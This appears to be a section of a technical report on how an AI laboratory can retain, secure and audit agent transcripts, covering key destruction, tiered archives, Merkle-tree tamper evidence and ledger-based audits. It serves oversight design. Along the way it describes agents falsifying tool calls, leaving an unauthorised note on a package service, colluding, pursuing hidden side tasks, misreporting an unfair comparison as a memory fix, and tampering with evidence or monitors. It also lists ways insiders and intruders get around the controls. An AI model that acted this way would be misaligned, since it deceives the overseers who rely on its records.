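Search systems also hold transcript content, which is easy to overlook. A search index may contain most of a transcript's words. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning so that software can find similar passages, and someone can sometimes reconstruct much of the text from it. The laboratory should encrypt the index and embeddings with the same day's key as the transcript, or delete them at the same time as the transcript. Setting working copies to expire would deal with many of the forgotten exports. A model trained on the transcripts retains some of their content even after the keys are destroyed.

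Cipher strength matters more for deletion than for most uses of encryption, because a thief can keep a stolen backup for decades. Boneh and Lipton therefore recommended longer keys than usual and suggested applying triple DES, a common cipher of the time, twice. Two years later, a purpose-built machine found a key for ordinary DES in less than three days. Modern ciphers with 256-bit keys have no known practical weakness, so mistakes in handling keys are a much more likely cause of failure.

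A laboratory can test most of these conditions by destroying the key to a dummy transcript and then running the same unique-string search it uses for a deleted workspace. It should also restore an old backup of the key service on an isolated machine and try to open the dummy transcript.

An intruder who could destroy keys, or an agent trying to hide its own misconduct, could erase a day's evidence from every backup by destroying 40 keys. Agents should have no permission to destroy keys, and destroying one ahead of schedule should require two people. The service could also disable a key for two weeks before destroying it, so that staff can reverse a mistake. That adds two weeks to the real retention period, but nobody can use the key during that time unless someone restores it first.

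Destroying a key protects stolen files that are still encrypted, but not transcripts that a thief has already decrypted. The reasoning blocks in published transcripts are still encrypted, though anyone may have copied them. Panfilov and colleagues propose that the companies permanently retire the keys behind those blocks. Before that, customers with a legitimate need for old conversations would have a limited time to prove they owned them and get the blocks reissued under a new key.

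## Tiered archives and reduced records

At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for security logs and access records to be kept on one-time programmable media, which nobody can overwrite or erase, so that an intruder can't remove the evidence of a break-in. They also call for copies of sensitive research data, such as exports and working snapshots, to expire. These controls are hard to apply together to an agent's transcript, because it is both a security log and research data. It shows which commands the agent ran and which files it opened, and it contains the text of those files.

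If a laboratory wrote its transcripts to permanent media, it could never delete the research they contain, but letting them all expire would erase its evidence of misconduct.

The controls ban indefinite copies only outside designated storage systems, so a laboratory could comply with both by designating its transcript archive, but the archive would still hold years of research. The laboratory could also encrypt the transcripts before writing them to permanent media and destroy the keys later, but this would make the research and the evidence unreadable at the same time.

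### Splitting each step

The laboratory can keep more of the evidence by splitting each step of a run into a short permanent entry and content that expires. Three steps from the learning-rate example would split like this:

| Step | Permanent entry | Content that expires |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the training script | Time, run number, agent's account, "read file", size, digest | The text of the script |
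| The agent halves the batch size | Time, run number, agent's account, "edit file", digest | The edit and the agent's reasoning |
| The agent submits a job | Time, run number, agent's account, "submit job", job number, digest | The settings file |

Some fields are hard to assign to either the permanent entry or the expiring content. A command can include the learning rate, for example, and a file name can reveal a project. The platform can replace each of these fields with a number in the permanent entry, and store the list that explains the numbers with the expiring content.

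An investigator could use the entries to put events in order, count the runs that wrote to a shared service, or compare an agent's actions with the network log. When one of OpenAI's agents left its note on the package service on May 12, an entry like this would have shown that an agent saved a file on a server meant for downloads, but not that the file was a request for help. Zhu and Pu's models, given only metadata, almost never found the step where a fault began.

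Splitting the record therefore resolves the conflict only for facts about who did what and when. The laboratory still has to decide how long to keep the content and who can read it.

### Four tiers

In a tiered archive, fewer people can read a transcript as it gets older. The periods below are examples.

| Tier | Contents | Readers | Delay | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | Full transcripts | The project's engineers and the monitoring system | Seconds | First 30 days |
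| Locked | Full transcripts | A named person, after a second person approves | Up to a day | Next 150 days |
| Investigation | Flagged runs and runs connected with them | The investigators on the case | About an hour | Until a named person closes the case |
| Permanent | Entries without content | Security staff and auditors | Seconds | Indefinitely |

The 180-day total is about twice the longest lag in the OpenAI incident. The settings and code needed to repeat a result stay with the project, under its own access rules.

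The locked tier delays access on purpose. When someone requests a locked transcript, the platform notifies the project's lead, who has a day to object. A thief with a stolen password would have to wait, and the account's real owner might hear of the request before the thief gets the transcript. Incident responders can't wait a day, so the person leading the response needs a way to skip the delay that leaves a permanent log entry each time it is used.

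The platform can lock a transcript without moving it to another disk, by withdrawing the engineers' permission to use that day's keys. It also has to remove the transcript from the ordinary search index.

### Rules for moving records

By default, a transcript moves between archive tiers according to its age, though three kinds of event override this schedule. The platform writes the permanent entries during the run, because waiting until day 180 would give an agent or an insider time to change the content first.

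The first is a flag from the monitor or a staff member, which sends the run to the investigation tier along with other runs that belong to the same project or used the same shared service around that time. The connected runs matter because agents can work together, and a narrow search can miss many of those involved, as OpenAI's first selection of transcripts did.

A random sample can preserve evidence of misconduct that the monitor misses. Suppose the platform keeps a random 1% of runs for two years, whether or not the monitor flagged them. If a kind of misconduct occurs in 300 runs, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 1% if it occurs in a single run. The platform should choose which runs to keep after they end, so that the agent has no access to that choice while it is working.

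Transcripts under a legal hold should still move to the locked tier after 30 days, because the hold stops deletion but doesn't require the laboratory to keep them online.

When several rules apply to one transcript, the platform should apply the longest retention period and the smallest group of readers that any of them specifies. An engineer who needs a locked transcript should get a copy that expires after a week, while the original stays locked.

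Before it destroys any keys on day 180, the platform has to check the lists of flags, samples and holds. If it can't reach one of the lists, it should wait, because a mistaken deletion can't be undone. Waiting leaves some old transcripts exposed for a few more days.

### Digests, chains and trees

Permanent entries are useful as evidence only if someone would notice a change to them. Some products sold as write-once storage are ordinary hard disks with software that blocks overwriting, and an insider with physical access may be able to bypass the software. Cryptography lets the laboratory detect changes on any kind of storage.

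*Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a way to stop an attacker who captures the machine holding a log from reading the entries made before the capture, or from changing or destroying them undetected. For each entry, the machine calculates a new key from the previous key with an irreversible function, then erases the previous key. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the starting key and can recalculate the rest. The attacker finds only the current key, which is enough to forge later entries but not earlier ones. If OpenAI's package service had kept such a log, its entries from before June 26, when agents gained administrator rights, would have been protected.

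A digest comes from a hash function, written H here. It turns a text of any length into a short string, usually 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Take three records from the schedule example:

1. The first job runs out of memory.
2. The agent halves the batch size.
3. The agent reports that the new schedule beats the old one.

The three records have digests d₁, d₂ and d₃. If someone rewrites record 2 to hide the unfair comparison, its digest will no longer match d₂. But someone who can also replace d₂ can hide the change.

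A *hash chain* makes each value depend on everything before it. With ‖ meaning "joined to", the chain for the three records is:

C₁ = H(d₁)
C₂ = H(C₁ ‖ d₂)
C₃ = H(C₂ ‖ d₃)

A change to record 2 alters d₂, which alters C₂ and then C₃. An auditor who wrote down C₃ earlier will see that it no longer matches. Removing record 2 has the same effect. But checking record 1 against C₃ requires the digests of all the later records, and a real log has millions.

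A *Merkle tree* joins the digests in pairs:

left = H(d₁ ‖ d₂)
right = H(d₃ ‖ empty)
root = H(left ‖ right)

To prove that record 2 is in the log, the laboratory gives the auditor record 2, d₁ and the value of "right". The auditor calculates d₂, then "left", then the root, and compares the result with the root on file. With three records this saves nothing, but the proof grows very slowly as the log gets longer. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) tested a tree on a log of 80 million events. A proof for a randomly chosen event was about 3 KB, whereas a hash chain might need 800 MB.

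Crosby and Wallach also showed how to check that a log has only grown. Suppose a fourth record arrives, with digest d₄. The right side becomes H(d₃ ‖ d₄), and the root changes. The laboratory gives the auditor "left", d₃ and d₄. The auditor recalculates the old root from "left" and d₃, and the new root from all three. If both match the roots on file, nobody has altered the first three records.

The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. Anthropic reported a billion decisions for August, or about 370 a second, so the prototype is fast enough for that volume.

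The roots have to be kept outside the laboratory's control. Anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite it and calculate a new root, and only someone with the old root will notice. Crosby and Wallach therefore have the people who add entries pass each root to outside auditors, and they mention publishing roots in a newspaper as another option. They stress that tampering goes undetected if nobody audits the log. In their slides, they note a similar weakness in write-only appliances, which are secure only if they work correctly.

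A published root gives competitors no useful information about the research, but the digest of a short, predictable record might. A thief who has the digest of a settings file could try likely learning rates until one produces the same digest. To prevent this, the platform can add a long random number to each record before calculating its digest. The number has to be part of the record so that anyone with a complete copy can still check the record against its digest.

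The laboratory can delete the content of record 2, keep its digest d₂, and still verify the rest of the tree. If a former employee or a law firm later produces a copy of record 2, the digest will show whether the copy is unaltered. The digest can't restore a lost record or show that the record was true. The tool calls that OpenAI's agents falsified would match their digests if the platform had calculated the digests after the falsification. Crosby and Wallach accept the same limit, since a malicious user of their log can insert garbage.

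Their design also suits an archive that deletes most of its contents. Whoever adds an event can mark it as important, and the tree carries the mark up to the root. The laboratory can later delete unmarked events and prove to an auditor that it deleted no marked ones. But an event must be marked when it enters the log, and a monitor may flag a transcript hours after the run. The platform should add the flag as a new, marked event, because holding back the original entries until the monitor finishes would leave time to tamper with them.

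Another of RAND's level 4 controls complicates the check. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend putting a unique marker in each user's copy of critical data so that the laboratory can trace a leak. The marker changes the copy's digest, so the platform has to record the new digest when it issues the copy.

### Auditing from a shorter record

A laboratory can answer only a few questions from the permanent entries, but a thief would want the full transcripts. A record of intermediate length might let the laboratory audit old runs after it has deleted the transcripts.

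In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested a record of this kind, which they call a ledger. One model read each transcript once and wrote a factual account of what the agent had done, without knowing which rules would be checked later. Another model then received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, and decided from the ledger alone whether the agent had broken the rule. Both steps used Google's open model Gemma 4 in its 12-billion-parameter version, which is small by current standards.

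The 900 transcripts were split equally among three benchmarks. In SHADE-Arena, agents do tasks such as managing email and booking travel, and in half of the selected runs the agent also completed a hidden side task. The other two, τ-bench and τ²-bench, simulate customer service for airlines, shops and a telephone company. For the main tests, a script computed the correct answers from the results of the agents' tool calls.

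The table compares several kinds of record on 100 SHADE-Arena transcripts and eight rules, each of which forbids one action. The score, AUC, is the chance that the model rates a transcript that breaks the rule as more suspicious than one that doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5.

| What the model read | AUC |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.881 |
| Detailed ledger, about 2,000 tokens on average | 0.882 |
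| An earlier version of the ledger, with a limit of 1,600 tokens | 0.818 |
| A list of tool calls, with addresses, amounts and file names that a script extracted | 0.802 |
| Concise summary | 0.743 |
| Transcript shortened by general-purpose compression software | 0.513 |
| The first tool calls only | 0.503 |

The detailed ledger did as well as the full transcript at about 7% of the length. The concise summary did much worse, partly because it had a tighter length limit.

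Checking the ledger was significantly more accurate than checking the full transcript on four of the study's eight sets of rules, and the other four showed no significant difference. The ledger did particularly well on SHADE-Arena rules that combine several facts, where the small model scored 0.777 with ledgers and 0.706 with full transcripts. A larger model, with 31 billion parameters, scored 0.713 with full transcripts. At a target of no more than 10% false alarms, the small model caught 60% of violations of these rules from the ledgers and 6% from the transcripts, while the larger model caught 45% from the transcripts.

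A shorter record can only produce better verdicts than the complete one if the model overlooks facts in the longer text. Two other results support this explanation. Adding the full log of actions to the ledger lowered the score on the combined rules by 0.086. When the small model had to list the relevant actions before giving a verdict, it did about as well with the full transcript as with the ledger. A frontier laboratory's own models might therefore gain no accuracy from ledgers. On the single-action rules, the 31-billion-parameter model already did better with the full transcripts, scoring 0.923.

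The token savings may matter more to such a laboratory. Checking eight rules separately took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens per SHADE-Arena transcript with a ledger, including the tokens used to write it, and 240,000 when the transcript was reread for each rule. Most of the saving disappears if an auditor can check all the rules at once. The ledger is useful when new rules are added over months, as they would be after an incident.

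### How research transcripts differ

Ledgers did worst on the material most similar to research. On 159 runs in which agents operated a computer, the detailed ledger scored 0.770, compared with 0.896 for the full transcript. The missing evidence was in file contents and command outputs, which took up most of the log. When Nagarajan and colleagues added the agents' state-changing actions to a more structured ledger, the score rose to 0.855, but the record became nearly as long as the transcript. In the schedule example, the evidence of the unfair comparison was also in files and outputs.

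Ledgers also scored 0.127 lower than the full transcripts on two rules about what a message said. In the telephone company's runs, where both the customer and the agent could act, the detailed ledgers often did not record who had done what. In a research run with several subagents, that omission could lead investigators to blame the wrong one.

Several features of the study limit how far it applies to a laboratory's archive. Nagarajan and colleagues excluded SHADE-Arena transcripts longer than 65,536 tokens, while many transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation ran to millions. They also removed the agents' hidden reasoning from the SHADE-Arena transcripts, so the results don't show whether a ledger could preserve the evidence of intent that investigators found in such reasoning. Finally, they didn't test agents that try to make the writing model omit something, though an agent that falsifies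 its tool calls might well try this.

Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep full transcripts, because every later check will miss any fact the ledger left out. They also want a person to read the original before any decision with serious consequences.

A good ledger is useful because it keeps each action together with its details, which would also make it valuable to a thief. An office agent's ledger records details such as recipients and amounts, while a research agent's would record learning rates, batch sizes and results. A thief could read an entire project's ledgers much faster than its transcripts. Nagarajan and colleagues say ledgers need the same access controls as transcripts, mainly because they contain personal data, but the case for strict controls is even stronger for research ledgers.

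Ledgers are therefore best kept in the locked tier with the transcripts. If somebody writes a new rule on day 100, auditors can apply it to the ledgers and open the transcripts of the suspicious runs. A ledger should normally be deleted along with its transcript after 180 days.

### Questions nobody thought to ask

Anyone who shortens a record has to guess what people will want to know later. In April, few people would have wanted a summary to list the files that agents saved on a package service, but by July those files were one of the most important things to know about the runs.

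Summaries also tend to repeat an agent's own account. In the schedule example, the agent described its change to the batch size as "fix memory error". A summary repeating those words would be accurate but would hide the mistake. Even the detailed ledgers left out specifics. Nagarajan and colleagues checked 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file, and found that detail next to the action in 71% of cases. One of the structured ledgers reduced ten purchases to a single line and omitted the amount needed to apply a spending rule. A similar ledger of the schedule run might record only that the agent "tested several variants".

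Redaction leaves the remaining text in its original wording, but it can hide connections between records. If the software replaces every access key with the word "removed", an investigator can't see that two agents used the same key. Replacing each key with its own label, such as "key 17", preserves that fact without exposing the key. Research content is harder to redact because it has no fixed format, and an agent may describe a secret method in ordinary words.

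A Merkle tree can make a redacted transcript more trustworthy. If the platform computes a digest for each passage, the laboratory can remove a passage and leave its digest in place. An outsider can then confirm that the remaining passages are unaltered and see where the gaps are. If OpenAI had published a Merkle root beforehand, readers could have checked the 30 published passages of its agents' reasoning this way, though they would still have had to trust the choice of passages.

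Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that a full transcript may expose proprietary reasoning, while a short summary may omit the evidence someone needs to challenge a decision. They recommend giving each group of readers its own view, linked to the same action and source record. Once the laboratory deletes the source record, nobody can check the views against it or write new ones.

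A laboratory can test its shortened records before relying on them. It could take the transcripts from an incident it has already investigated, have them shortened by a model that has been given no other information about the incident, and check how many of the investigators' findings someone could reach from the shortened versions. The test covers only questions that people have already asked. For other questions, the laboratory can use the random sample of full transcripts.

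### A policy for 120 GB a day

Suppose a laboratory's agents write 120 GB of transcripts a day, the low estimate for 30,000 agents, and it adopts the tiers above. The table also assumes that:

- the monitor flags two runs in every thousand;
- each flagged run brings 20 connected runs with it, and investigators keep them all for a year;
- each permanent entry takes up 200 bytes, and the agents make a billion decisions a month.

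| Part of the archive | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Online | 120 GB × 30 days | 3.6 TB |
| Locked | 120 GB × 150 days | 18 TB |
| Flagged and connected runs | 5 GB × 365 days | 1.8 TB |
| Random sample | 1.2 GB × 730 days | 0.9 TB |
| Permanent entries | 6.5 GB × 365 days | 2.4 TB more each year |

Some transcripts appear twice in the table, because flagged and sampled runs spend their first 180 days in the other tiers as well.

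If the laboratory instead kept every transcript online for a year, it would have about 44 TB online. The policy reduces that by about 92%. The value to a thief falls by less, because the newest transcripts are worth the most. If a transcript's value halves every 240 days, the 30 days online hold about 13% of the value of a full year, a reduction of 87%. A thief who also got into the locked tier would have 180 days of transcripts, worth about 62% of the year's value. Most of the protection therefore depends on the approvals for the locked tier.

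The policy makes engineers' daily work harder, because a transcript may be locked by the time a larger experiment exposes a fault. If engineers make dozens of access requests a day, the people approving them will stop reading them carefully. A project with that many requests should keep its transcripts online longer.

The laboratory permanently loses most full transcripts after 180 days, including any it might later have wanted for training. The policy would have preserved every transcript in the July incident. But if an intruder stayed for 393 days, the average in the BRICKSTORM campaign, the transcripts from the first 213 days would be gone by the time of discovery, except for flagged runs, sampled runs and any under a legal hold. The permanent entries would still show what the agents did in that period. If the laboratory also keeps permanent entries of who reads the transcripts, those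 would show which ones the intruder opened.

Several kinds of attacker could get around the tiers. An employee can read their own project's transcripts for 30 days, so one who copies a few every week never needs the locked tier. Two people who collude can approve each other's requests. An intruder who controls the key service can bypass the approvals, and an agent can falsify its transcript during the run, before any of these rules apply.

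Tiered archives do not stop people from disclosing what they know. The experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence threats, such as getting an employee to reveal something in conversation, highly feasible for all five classes of attacker.
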